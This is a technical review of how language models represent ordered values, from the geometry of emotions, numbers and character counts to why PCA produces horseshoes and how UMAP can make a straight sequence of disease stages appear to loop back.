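The results without this penalty are more informative. Yamauchi and Aizawa correlated the distances between emotions in the embeddings with distances based on the circle. Before any extra training, the correlation was 0.57 and 0.52 for two embedding models and 0.22 for Llama 3.2 3B, an ordinary text generator. With the circular penalty, it was between 0.71 and 0.76 for all three. When they instead trained the block to push all the emotions apart equally, the correlation was between 0.22 and 0.55, and the emotions formed separate clusters in no regular arrangement when plotted.

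Even the 0.57 is weak evidence of a natural circle. The distance measure adds a fixed amount whenever one emotion is positive and the other negative, so a model that separated only pleasant from unpleasant feelings would still score fairly well. In most comparisons, the circular training also made the emotions harder to tell apart. Twelve emotions on a circle are only 30 degrees from their neighbours, while emotions with their own directions can be about 90 degrees apart.

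An analysis can also impose a circle. In their intervention experiments, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to map five principal components onto seven equally spaced points, one for each weekday. Such a flexible probe could bring almost any seven centroids fairly close to a circle. The rings from the autoencoder are better evidence because its training did not specify the order of the days.

### Numbers that a model recalls

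Some ordered values don't appear in the text. In an early study of such values, *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2, now an old model, questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" They recorded the activation at the last token of the name. The name doesn't contain the birth year, 1902, so any order in these activations has to come from what the model has learned about the person. They tested six properties (birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude), with 1,000 well-known people or places for each.

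The study found the relevant directions with partial least squares, which picks the directions that vary together with the model's answer, whereas PCA picks those that vary most. In the 13-billion-parameter version, seven directions accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in birth year. The figure was 43 per cent for elevation and at least 79 per cent for every other property. Two to six directions generally gave 95 per cent of the best score. The method found no such directions when the labels were shuffled.

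Heinzerling and Inui call these representations monotonic, meaning that the value rises as one moves along a direction. We can therefore read the order from them, but this tells us little about their shape. The extra directions could mean that the values lie on a curve, or they could help the regression cancel out unrelated differences between people. Longitude is strictly a cyclic order because it wraps around at 180 degrees. A linear method still fitted it well, presumably because few well-known places lie near the line where it wraps.

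### Counting characters

The most detailed picture of an open order comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, such as an old email. The model has to count the characters since the last line break, but its input comes as tokens of varying length, so it must add up those lengths.

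Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve. Its top six principal components hold 95 per cent of the variance, and in the first three it looks like a helix. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 still predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so an accurate linear probe doesn't show that the counts lie on a straight line. Ten autoencoder-style features cover the curve, each responding to a range of counts, and the ranges widen as the count grows. One feature responds between about 35 and 55 characters.

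The curve has two ends, but similarity doesn't fall steadily along it. Nearby counts have similar activations, counts further apart have negative cosine similarity, and at still greater distances the similarity becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing. A late count can therefore be closer to an early count than a middle count is, even though counts are not circular, if distance is measured by cosine, as Marinescu and colleagues did for disease stages.

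The number of dimensions seems to depend on how many values the model must distinguish. The researchers tracked the number of characters left on the line only when it was below 40, and two components explain 92 per cent of the variance in its representation. Near the end of the model, where it compares the space left with the length of the next word, the counts from 1 to 15 lie on curves that bend only moderately.

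### Digits, sizes and months in a small model

Straight lines do occur in a simpler setting. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained tiny transformers to compare neighbours in a hidden order. The vectors for 15 items settled close to a line, and their positions along it correlated at 0.96 with their true rank. Singh argues that this is the cheapest solution when comparing is the only task. If the model reads the order off a single direction $w$, and neighbours must be at least $\gamma$ apart along it, then the smallest vectors that work are evenly spaced points on $w$:

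$$h_i = \gamma\left(i - \tfrac{N-1}{2}\right)w$$

for items numbered 0 to $N-1$.

Singh then looked for the same thing in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained model, using the digits 0 to 9, the months, and size adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic". The results were less consistent. For digits, rank had a correlation of about 0.81 with position on PC2, because PC1 mostly separates "0" from the other digits. Singh suggests that this is because zero has different uses. In some middle layers, a probe predicting each digit from the other nine did worse than always guessing the average. The paper is inconsistent about whether digits or sizes are more cleanly ordered.

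There is good evidence from other models that months form a circle, but Singh's correlation of 0.41 for months adds almost nothing to it. Singh interprets the correlation as a sign that months are cyclic and don't fit on a line. On an evenly spaced circle of twelve months, however, the correlation on any one component can be anywhere from 0 to 0.79, depending on how the circle is rotated, although at least one component must reach 0.56 if the circle fills two of the components searched. Months in random order would reach 0.41 about one time in five on a single component, and nearly half the time on the best of three.

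The set-up may partly explain this. Singh fed each word to the model without a surrounding sentence and, when the tokenizer split a word, averaged the representations of the pieces. Some of the differences between months may therefore come from how the tokenizer splits them.

### Brackets, code, tables and magnitudes

Bassi and Tomar tested whether the character-count result holds for other ordered quantities. They used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B, training probes on 4,000 token positions and testing them on 1,000 others. They also counted the principal components needed to cover 90 per cent of the variance among the centroids. The last column below gives their explanation of where the value comes from.

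| Quantity | Values | Probe score on new data | Components for 90% of variance | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table column | 0–8 | 98–99.6% correct | 1 | The token itself |
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 53–57% correct | 1 | The token itself |
| Python indentation | 0–5 | 94–95% correct | 2–3 | Several positions |
| Table row | 0–14 | 75–82% correct | 1–4 | Several positions |
| Order of magnitude | 0–8 | $R^2$ of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 | The meaning of the text |

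Table columns are the only quantity that is both easy to read and close to one-dimensional. The bracket result is much less reliable because the probes clearly overfit. They got at least 99 per cent of the training positions right but little more than half of the new ones. Bassi and Tomar think the probes learned accidental links between particular bracket characters and particular depths. The single component is also doubtful, since it may mostly separate depth 0 from the other depths.

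For magnitude, none of the 20 autoencoder features that varied most with it rose or fell steadily in either Gemma model.

### Can the model read the value off the token?

Bassi and Tomar attribute the pattern to what they call local computability. When a model can read the value from the token in front of it, the centroids form a clean line from the start. When the model has to combine several positions, the shape needs more dimensions and attention builds it up over the layers. When the value depends on meaning, there may be no clean shape at all. They call this explanation tentative because it rests on so few tasks.

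The explanation does not fit its own examples well. An opening bracket looks the same at depth 2 as at depth 9, so the model has to count the brackets before it. A column separator also looks the same in every column. Indentation is arguably the most local of the five, because many tokenizers have a single token for a run of spaces. The order of magnitude of a whole number is its number of digits minus one, so finding it requires counting digits but not understanding what the number means.

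The layers at which the probes did best also suggest that the model cannot read the table column from the token. If it could, the earliest layers should be enough, but the best scores came at layers 12, 16 and 24. For magnitude, the probes did best at layer 0 or 2 in two of the three models. The best layer is only a rough guide, because the magnitude probe in the larger Gemma overfitted badly in the deeper layers.

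Tokenization may explain why the magnitudes are messy. Gemma and Qwen split numbers into single digits and process them from left to right, so at the first digit they have no information about how many will follow. If the labelled positions include first digits, the number's value is not yet determined at those positions.

Other studies found counterexamples in both directions. A model can read a digit directly from its token, yet Singh found digits in rank order only on the second component, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the numbers 0 to 99 form a helix with several periods. The character count depends on every token since the last line break, but its centroids follow an orderly curve. A model has to recall birth years, but Heinzerling and Inui could still read them from a few directions.

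Part of the confusion comes from treating the number of components as a measure of how orderly a representation is. The character-count curve is one-dimensional, since a single number gives the position on it, but it twists through six dimensions. By Bassi and Tomar's count, it could look as diffuse as magnitude does. Gurnee and colleagues also found curves shaped like the seam of a baseball for rows and columns in larger tables, which a single component would miss.

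The pattern also weakens in Qwen. At its most one-dimensional layer, PC1 seems to hold between 95 and nearly 100 per cent of the variance for brackets, indentation, table rows and even magnitude. A jump to nearly 100 per cent in such different tasks could have a trivial cause. Many language models produce very large activations at the first token of a text, and that token usually has indentation 0 or row 0. A few of these activations could move one centroid far from the others, and PC1 would then mostly measure that distance.

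A better explanation may be how much practice the model has had with a concept. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the shapes they found are so clear because the model does the task well and because line breaking comes up often and naturally in its training text. Practice would explain both the months and the character count, whether the value sits in one token or is spread over fifty. This explanation is harder to test because nobody has measured how well each model handles each ordered concept and compared that with the shape.

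### What this would predict for disease stages

Disease stages are among the hardest ordered values to read from a single token. To recognize "unable to walk without assistance" as a late stage of Parkinson's, the model must combine the whole phrase with what it has learned about the illness. Local computability would therefore group disease stages with magnitude. A probe should recover some of the order, but the centroids should spread over several dimensions with no clear progression.

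This explanation predicts a diffuse arrangement rather than a circle. In a diffuse arrangement, which stage lies closest to health would be nearly arbitrary, and this fits the near-random average scores that Marinescu and colleagues found. The fit is only mild support because the explanation does poorly elsewhere.

Disease stages might instead lie in order along a rippled curve, as character counts do, with the ripples bringing later stages back near earlier ones. These returns would then come at a fairly regular distance along the order, whichever stage one starts from. In Llama's last layer, the stage closest to health was 6, 7, 8 or 9, depending on the disease, so the four diseases share no common distance. However, the stages of different diseases may not match up evenly.

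A more specific guess is that models represent "healthy with no symptoms" unusually, as they do some other first values. Bracket depth 0 and the digit "0" each have their own direction, and in the smaller Gemma, Bassi and Tomar found four features that were active in several of their tasks, all of which mainly detected the value 0. The healthy stage may differ from every stage of illness by more than those stages differ from each other. All the later stages would then be about equally far from it, and small differences in wording would decide which came closest. Distances from death would be less affected, unless death is an outlier too, and the published scores do look more orderly when measured from death. Anyone with the activations could check this by dropping the healthy sentence and measuring from stage 2.

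## Why does an order with two ends bend into a horseshoe?

Years, ages and character counts have two ends and never repeat, but language models represent them as points along curves. Statisticians knew about such curves long before anyone plotted a language model's activations. Archaeologists saw them when putting finds in date order, and ecologists when comparing the plants and animals of different places. Psychologists call the pattern the Guttman effect, but its usual name is the horseshoe, a bent curve with two separate ends.

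A horseshoe appears when neighbouring values are similar and the similarity fades with distance along the order. On a two-dimensional plot, the bend can put the last value closer to the first than the middle values are, even if the order never turns back toward its start in the full space.

### Votes along a straight line

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods*, worked out the mathematics of the horseshoe, using votes in the US House of Representatives in 2005. They kept the 401 members who had voted on at least 90 per cent of 669 roll calls, and defined the distance between two members as roughly the share of roll calls on which they disagreed. They applied multidimensional scaling, which takes a table of distances and looks for points that reproduce them. For ordinary straight-line distances, this is equivalent to PCA. The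 three-dimensional plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party.

A model used to explain the horseshoe places each legislator at a point on a left-right line and gives each bill a cut-point on the same line. Legislators to the left of the cut-point vote one way and those to the right vote the other way, so two legislators disagree on a bill only if its cut-point falls between them. If the cut-points are evenly spread, the share of bills on which two legislators disagree equals the distance between them on the line.

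In this model, political positions lie on a straight line, but the voting records form a curve. This happens because the bills that separate the left from the centre differ from those that separate the centre from the right. Each bill is a separate dimension in the data, so the step from left to centre is at right angles to the step from centre to right.

Diaconis and colleagues trusted small distances more than large ones, so they replaced each distance $d$ with $1 - e^{-d}$, which hardly changes small distances and squeezes large ones together. This bent the path a little further. They note that much of the mathematics stays the same without this step, and that PCA on the raw votes gives a similar picture.

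The order along each horseshoe mostly matched outside ratings of how liberal or conservative the members were. But Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, both Republicans, ended up far apart, at ranks 248 and 373, even though each had taken the liberal side on 3 of 20 key votes. They had never done so on the same vote. A horseshoe arranges items by how similar they are, which may not be the order the researcher has in mind.

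### Why the components are waves

Suppose the similarity of two values (the dot product of their vectors) depends only on how many steps apart they are, and falls as that number grows. Neighbouring values are then similar, so PC1 gives them similar scores. PCA subtracts the mean first, so the scores must average zero and can't all have the same sign. The most slowly changing pattern that meets both conditions runs from low at one end to high at the other, which is roughly half a wave.

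The scores on PC2 must be uncorrelated with those on PC1. The slowest-varying pattern that meets this condition is high at both ends and low in the middle, or the reverse, which is roughly a full wave. Plotting PC2 against PC1 therefore gives a U. Later components are waves of increasing frequency.

For a member at position $x$ on a line from 0 to 1, Diaconis and colleagues derived these first two components, leaving out scale and a small constant:

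$$\text{PC1} \propto \sin\big(3.67\,(x - \tfrac12)\big), \qquad \text{PC2} \propto \cos\big(6.39\,(x - \tfrac12)\big)$$

The sine peaks before the end of the line, so PC1 turns back slightly over the first and last 7 per cent of the line. This curls the tips of the horseshoe inwards, and PC1 alone puts the values nearest each end in the wrong order. It also means PC2 is not strictly a function of PC1, though the U is a good approximation. The paper's closing remark that the first component can always be taken as increasing doesn't fit these formulas. In the voting data, too, the most extreme members sit slightly inside the tips.

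Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, found the same link between principal components and waves in physical systems whose statistics are the same everywhere on a grid, so the explanation does not depend on politics.

### From votes to words

Karkada and colleagues showed how ordinary text could produce these shapes. Their theory, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, concerns word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of language model that learns one fixed vector per word from which words appear near each other. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ close together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities, the quantity that matters is

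$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

$M_{ij}$ is positive when words $i$ and $j$ appear together more often than chance would predict. Training makes the dot product of the two words' vectors approximate $M_{ij}$, so a table of how often words appear together determines the geometry of the vectors.

Their central assumption is that, for words on a common scale, $M_{ij}$ depends only on the distance between them. March and May should appear together about as often, relative to chance, as August and October. They call this translation symmetry, because moving both words along the scale by the same amount changes nothing. In text from Wikipedia, the pattern held well for months and years, and co-occurrence fell off roughly exponentially with the interval:

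$$C(\Delta x) = e^{-\Delta x/\sigma}$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the distance between two words on a scale from $-1$ to $1$, and a larger $\sigma$ means slower fading. For a cyclic order, the formula sums the contributions from going round the cycle any number of times in both directions, since a text that mentions "April" may refer to this year's January or the next.

In the cyclic case, the components come in pairs, $a_n\cos(\pi n x)$ and $a_n\sin(\pi n x)$. The first pair has equal amplitudes and completes exactly one wave, so it traces a circle. The next pair adds a ripple to the circle, which gives the months a saddle shape in three dimensions.

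Proposition 3 in the paper covers open orders. With many evenly spaced words, and enough dimensions to hold all the components, the vector for the word at position $x$ is

$$\big[\,a_1 \sin_{k_1}(k_1x),\ \ a_2\cos_{k_2}(k_2x),\ \ a_3\sin_{k_3}(k_3x),\ \dots\big], \qquad a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}}$$

The subscripts on the sine and cosine mean that each wave is shifted to average zero and rescaled to a standard size. The frequencies $k_n$ satisfy $\tan k = -\sigma k$ for the sines and $\tan k = k/(1+\sigma(1+\sigma)k^2)$ for the cosines. Setting $\sigma = 2$ gives the same waves Diaconis and colleagues found for Congress.

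The first two waves, PC1 and PC2, have the same frequency and strength in a cyclic order, so they trace a circle. In an order with two ends, PC2 has a higher frequency than PC1 and is weaker, and the curve is a horseshoe that doesn't close.

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on embeddings of the 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia. They used the text itself to estimate how quickly co-occurrence fades, so the predicted curves weren't simply fitted to the embeddings. The months formed the expected circle. The years from 1700 to 2020 formed the expected open curve, with small kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years. The language model Gemma 2 2B showed the same overall shapes for prompts such as "In the year 1776".

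The theory assumes that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, but on Wikipedia about half of them are negative. As a result, the theory often gets the overall size of the components wrong, though their relative sizes and frequencies fit well. The proofs also don't cover transformers, which change a word's vector according to its context, so for Gemma the evidence is that the shapes look alike.

Words can end up close together even if they appear together no more often than chance. Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance, and the months still formed a circle. This happened because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. The order of the months could be recovered from ten highly seasonal words, but not from the number words "one" to "seventeen".

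### Nine stages of an invented disease

A simple example shows how a horseshoe can look like a return to the start. A hypothetical disease has nine stages. The first has no symptoms, and each later stage keeps the earlier symptoms and adds one, so the last has eight. Eight numbers describe each stage, one per symptom, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. The squared distance between two stages is then the number of symptoms that differ, which is the number of steps between them.

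This disease only ever gets worse. The order is perfectly readable along one direction, the one that counts symptoms, and the stages are evenly spaced along it. But each new symptom is a new dimension, so every step is at right angles to all the others. For stage $j$, PCA gives

$$\text{PC1} = \cos(20j - 10°), \qquad \text{PC2} = \cos(40j - 20°)$$

before scaling. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, these points lie exactly on a U-shaped parabola. Stages 1 and 9 have the same PC2, 0.94, while stage 5 is at the bottom with $-1$.

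In the data, however, PC2's wave is only 0.51 times as tall as PC1's. Many plotting programs stretch each axis to fill the frame, and some analyses rescale every component to the same variance. Either choice makes PC2 look as important as PC1. The table gives the distance from stage 1, in units of the height of PC1's wave, when the two waves are equally tall, when PC2 is halved, and when all eight components are included.

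| Distance from stage 1 to stage | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 and PC2, equally tall | 0.46 | 1.16 | 1.82 | 2.18 | 2.16 | 1.97 | 1.90 | 1.97 |
| PC1 and PC2, PC2 halved | 0.25 | 0.65 | 1.07 | 1.38 | 1.58 | 1.72 | 1.86 | 1.97 |
| All eight components | 0.74 | 1.04 | 1.28 | 1.47 | 1.65 | 1.80 | 1.95 | 2.08 |

When the PC1 and PC2 waves are equally tall, stage 9 is 1.97 from stage 1 and stage 5 is 2.18 away, so the late stages seem to come back toward stage 1. When PC2 is halved, stage 5 is only 1.38 away, closer than stage 9, and the apparent return disappears even though the disease is the same in every row.

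### The same shape from a random walk

The invented disease has a real progression, but the same horseshoe can appear without one. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that takes each step in a random direction. In a space with far more dimensions than there are steps, two random steps are almost always nearly at right angles. The distances are therefore nearly the same as for the disease whose symptoms accumulate, and so are the components. After $t$ of $n$ steps, component $k$ is proportional to

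$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

and for a long walk it holds a share $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance. That is about 61 per cent for PC1 and 15 per cent for PC2. They checked this with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the plots matched the formula closely.

Here, two components hold three quarters of the variance and trace a smooth curve, but this shows only that each point is near the one before. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) describes such wave-like patterns. The horseshoe is therefore weak evidence that a model represents severity as such, and a random walk is a sensible null model for any claim based on the curve.

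Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied random walks that are pulled back towards a central point. Such a walk keeps passing near the centre in two or three dimensions, but in a very high-dimensional space it moves away until the pull balances the random steps. It then wanders at a nearly constant distance from the centre and practically never returns, because there are so many other directions to move in. So if late disease stages move back towards the healthy one in a model's full space, random drift is an unlikely explanation.

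### When similarity fades quickly

Plotting the components at their true strengths removes the false return in the invented disease, because its symptoms accumulate in a way that corresponds to very slow fading of similarity in Proposition 3. When similarity fades faster, the false return can remain, because PC1 turns back further at the ends and PC2 becomes nearly as strong as PC1.

Suppose there are nine stages. Each stage has a similarity of 1 with itself, and the similarity between two stages halves with every step between them. The next table shows the distances from stage 1, this time with both components at their true strength.

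| Distance from stage 1 to stage | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 and PC2, true strength | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.08 | 0.97 |
| All eight components | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.39 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

On the plot, stage 9 is closer to stage 1 than stages 5 to 8 are, even though both axes use the same scale. In the full space, the distance from stage 1 grows with every stage, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The plot's two components capture only about half of the variance, and the other half contains most of what separates the late stages from stage 1.

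The faster the fading, the more the plot resembles a loop. By Proposition 3, with many closely spaced values, the two ends come together on the plot of PC1 and PC2 as $\sigma$ approaches zero. But the leading components are then all about equally strong, so a little noise could easily reshuffle them, and a clean ring would be unlikely in practice. The share of variance in the first two components is therefore worth checking before interpreting the gap between the ends.

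### A return in the full space needs extra similarity

The full-space rows have to increase. If similarity depends only on the separation $s$, the squared distance between two values is

$$\|x_i - x_j\|^2 = C(0) + C(0) - 2\,C(s)$$

The first two terms are the squared lengths of the two vectors. The last term shrinks as similarity falls, so the distance grows. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the distances, because it shifts every point by the same amount.

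Cosine distance, which Marinescu and colleagues used for the disease stages, behaves the same way on the original vectors because they all have the same length. If a researcher subtracts the mean first, the cosine similarity can rise slightly again for the most distant stages. In the invented disease, the similarity with stage 1 then falls to $-0.66$ at stage 7 and rises to $-0.59$ at stage 9. This happens because the vectors now start from the middle of the curve, where the angle between two stages no longer depends only on how far apart they are.

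Later stages can get closer to the first stage again in Euclidean distance only if one of the assumptions fails. The vectors might differ in length, and a late stage with an unusually short vector could be close to every other stage, including the first. Or two stages far apart in the order might have something in common unrelated to their position.

Karkada and colleagues give an example of extra similarity. Gemma processes years digit by digit, and its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble each other because the years end in the same digits. Similarity therefore rises again when two years are a multiple of 100 years apart. The word "May" is a smaller example. In word embeddings, it sits away from its place on the circle of months because it also expresses possibility. In Gemma, this distortion fades when the prompt makes clear that "May" means the month.

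Descriptions of health and of late illness might appear in similar contexts. A text about recovery could mention being bedridden and being symptom-free in the same paragraph, and a table of outcomes could list "healthy" next to "died". The experiment with seasonal words suggests that sharing neighbouring words might be enough to bend the order, even if the two descriptions never appear together. This is a hypothesis, since Karkada and colleagues studied months, years and US states, and nobody seems to have counted the relevant phrases in medical text.

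The faster similarity fades from one stage to the next, the less extra similarity stage 7 needs to be closer to stage 1 than stage 3 is. If similarity halves with each step, stage 3 has a similarity of 0.25 with stage 1, and stage 7 has 0.016, so stage 7 would need about 0.23 more. If similarity falls to a fifth with each step, stage 3 has only 0.04, and an extra 0.04 for stage 7 would be enough. A few shared words in the test sentences could then decide which of the two is closer to stage 1.

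A horseshoe alone can't produce the scores that Marinescu and colleagues reported. In every row of both tables, stage 3 is the closest to stage 1 once stage 2 is left out, so their measure would register a perfect open order. Stage 6 or 7 could come out closest only with some extra similarity, a lot of noise, or a distortion from UMAP rather than PCA.

### When a straight line is the cheaper solution

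Singh reached the opposite conclusion about geometry, that an ordered concept should lie on a straight line. In the argument for the tiny transformers, the model reads the order along one fixed direction $w$, of length 1, and neighbours must be at least $\gamma$ apart. Weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, favours the shortest vectors that meet this requirement. The problem is then

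$$\min \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \|h_i\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot h_{i+1} - w\cdot h_i \ge \gamma$$

where $h_i$ is the vector for item $i$. Proposition 1 in Singh's paper gives the solution in three steps. Any part of a vector at right angles to $w$ adds length without helping the comparison, so the best solution has none, and all the items lie on the line through $w$. Any gap wider than $\gamma$ can shrink, which brings the items closer to the middle and shortens the vectors, so all the gaps equal $\gamma$. Finally, the total length is smallest when the items are centred on zero.

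A bent path has a larger total squared length than a straight line that does the same job. If we stretch the invented disease until its stages are $\gamma$ apart along the direction that counts symptoms, and centre it, its total squared length is about 1.8 times that of Singh's line. This argument fits Singh's experiments, in which models trained without weight decay never formed the ordered line.

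The paper gives the wrong reason why, in the trained models, the items at the ends were spaced further apart than those in the middle. Singh says the end items can drift outwards with little penalty because each has only one neighbour. But the proof already takes this into account and still gives equal gaps, and moving an end item outwards adds the largest penalty of any move, because its vector is already the longest.

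A better explanation is that the real training objective has no fixed margin. Cross-entropy, the loss Singh used, keeps rewarding wider gaps, but by less as they widen. Weight decay pulls every item towards the centre, and the combined pull on all the items beyond a gap compresses it. That pull is strongest at the middle gaps, so they end up narrowest.

Karkada and Singh reach different shapes because they put different constraints on the vectors. Singh's model only has to get neighbouring comparisons right, and its vectors can have any similarities that allow this. In Karkada's theory, the dot products have to match the co-occurrence of every pair of words, which a straight line can't do. For nine evenly spaced items on Singh's line, the middle vector has length zero and the two at the ends are the longest. The similarity of two items therefore depends on their positions as well as the distance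 between them, which breaks translation symmetry.

Singh's assumptions suit a small model with a single task. A large language model has to predict all kinds of text about an illness, including which symptoms belong to which stage, so Karkada's assumptions probably fit it better. Both pressures can also act on the same model. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that if a random walk has a constant drift, PC1 follows the drift once there are enough steps. Likewise, if a model kept a direction for severity, like the axis of the helix for numbers, alongside the details of each stage, its PC1 could be nearly straight, and it would be harder for the curve to turn back toward its start in the full space.

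## Can UMAP or t-SNE turn a line into a loop?

PCA can make two distant points look close on a plot, but it can't make two close points look far apart, because a projection never lengthens distances. UMAP, which Marinescu and colleagues used for the disease stages, can do both, because it creates a new arrangement based on which points are near each other. With few points and a high neighbour setting, it can treat the two ends of a straight line as neighbours before it places any points on the plot. t-SNE, an older method that works in a similar way, shares most of these problems.

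### From distances to links

UMAP first turns the data into a network, then lays the network out in the plane (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018).

For each point $x_i$, UMAP finds the $k$ nearest other points, using whatever distance measure $d$ the researcher chooses. It gives each of these neighbours a link strength between 0 and 1:

$$v_{j|i} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\ d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

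Here $\rho_i$ is the distance from $x_i$ to its nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour always gets a strength of 1, however far away it is. The width $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly the strength falls with distance beyond that. UMAP chooses $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that the $k$ strengths add up to $\log_2 k$. Points outside the $k$ nearest neighbours get a strength of 0.

The link from one point to another often has a different strength from the link back. UMAP combines the two strengths into one, $v_{ij} = v_{j|i} + v_{i|j} - v_{j|i}v_{i|j}$, which is at least as large as either.

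In the second phase, each point gets a position $y_i$ in the plane. UMAP measures closeness there by

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + a\,\|y_i-y_j\|^{2b}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on how tightly the researcher lets the points pack. It then moves the points around to bring each $w_{ij}$ near its $v_{ij}$, by reducing the total

$$C = \sum_{i\neq j} v_{ij}\log\frac{v_{ij}}{w_{ij}} + (1-v_{ij})\log\frac{1-v_{ij}}{1-w_{ij}}$$

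As *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022) explains, the first term attracts linked points and the second pushes points apart.

t-SNE also gives each point its own width, which it derives from a chosen effective number of neighbours called the perplexity. The main difference is that t-SNE turns closeness into probabilities that must add up to 1 over all pairs, so moving one pair affects every other. UMAP has no such requirement, which makes it faster.

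### What the links leave out

Two points that aren't neighbours have a link strength of 0, whether they are moderately far apart or at opposite ends of the data. Only repulsion acts between them, and it fades quickly with distance. With $a = b = 1$, an unlinked pair at distance $d$ on the plot adds $\log(1 + 1/d^2)$ to the total. That is 0.69 at a distance of 1, 0.010 at a distance of 10 and 0.0025 at a distance of 20.

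UMAP's loss is therefore almost the same whether the ends of a long line sit 10 or 20 units apart. The line can bend into a C with very little increase in loss, and late values then seem to return towards the first. Closing the C completely is harder, because unlinked ends repel each other strongly once they nearly touch.

UMAP also discards density, because the strengths of a point's links to its $k$ nearest neighbours always add up to $\log_2 k$, whether the point is in a tight clump or on its own.

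The links also don't preserve scale. Doubling every distance in the data, or adding the same amount to each, leaves all the link strengths unchanged. Nine sentences with almost identical activations can therefore give the same plot as nine very different ones. UMAP enlarges tiny differences between sentences to fill the plot, including any that come from a stray word.

### How a straight line gets its ends tied

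Each point's strengths must add up to a fixed total, and this has an odd effect on short sequences. Suppose there are nine stages, and each counts the other eight as neighbours. The table gives the merged link strength between stage 1 and each later stage in two cases. In the first, the stages are evenly spaced on a straight line. In the second, similarity halves with every step, as in an example from the previous section, and distance is cosine distance.

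| Link strength from stage 1 to stage | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Similarity halves each step | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

In both cases, each stage is farther from stage 1 than the one before, but the link to stage 1 gets stronger again at the end. This increase is slight on the straight line. When similarity halves at each step, stage 9 has a stronger link to stage 1 than stage 5 does.

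This happens because a stage at the end of the sequence has neighbours on only one side. With fewer close neighbours, it needs a larger width to reach the total UMAP requires. In the second case, the width is 0.33 at the ends and 0.19 in the middle. A larger width strengthens a stage's links to distant stages, and the link between the two end stages is strengthened twice because both have large widths. t-SNE shows a smaller rise of the same kind in the second case, at a perplexity of 5.

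If the plot could match every link exactly, again with $a = b = 1$, stage 9 would be 1.22 from stage 1, and stage 7 would be 1.53 from it. A real layout has to compromise between all 36 pairs of stages, so the final picture may differ. But even before the layout begins, the links favour a curve that turns back towards stage 1.

With a hundred stages and 15 neighbours, the effect would vanish because the first and last stages would have no link. Even in the nine-stage example, stage 1 is linked more strongly to stage 3 than to stage 9. So the effect alone can't explain why Llama put stage 7 of Parkinson's closest to health.

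### Thirty-six sentences and fifteen neighbours

Marinescu and colleagues set the number of neighbours, $k$, to 15, the usual default, for at most 36 sentences. If they projected all 36 together, each sentence was linked to about two in five of the others. A separate projection for each disease would have had only nine points, fewer than $k$.

McInnes and colleagues describe $k$ as the scale at which UMAP treats the data as roughly flat, and they warn that UMAP loses features smaller than that. If a model groups sentences by disease, all nine stages of an illness fit inside one neighbourhood of 15, so UMAP would average out a loop of that size.

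The repulsion also works badly with so few points. Each time UMAP pulls a linked pair together, it pushes one of the two points away from a few random points, which it assumes are not linked to it. This assumption is nearly always right in a large dataset. But with 36 sentences, at least two in five of the random choices are linked neighbours, so UMAP often pushes linked points apart. McInnes and colleagues justify choosing the points uniformly only for "sufficiently large data sets".

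Another problem is that all four series share the healthy sentence. Unless the researchers removed the duplicates, the 36 sentences gave only 33 distinct points, with its four copies at distance zero from each other.

Under UMAP's formula, each copy gives a strength of 1 to the other three copies and to the nearest different sentence. These strengths add up to 4, which already exceeds the required total of $\log_2 15 \approx 3.91$, so no width can satisfy the rule. The search drives the width towards zero, and nearly all the remaining strengths vanish. Among the strengths it assigns, the healthy sentence keeps a strong link to one other sentence, the nearest, even if that sentence is only slightly closer than the rest.

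Rounding errors could make the copies differ slightly. The copies would then use up 3 of the 3.91, leaving 0.91 for all the other sentences to share. Links from a stage to the healthy sentence would remain in either case and weaken the effect. Still, UMAP is least reliable at the point from which the study measures return, and a small, incidental difference in wording could determine which single sentence UMAP pulls toward it.

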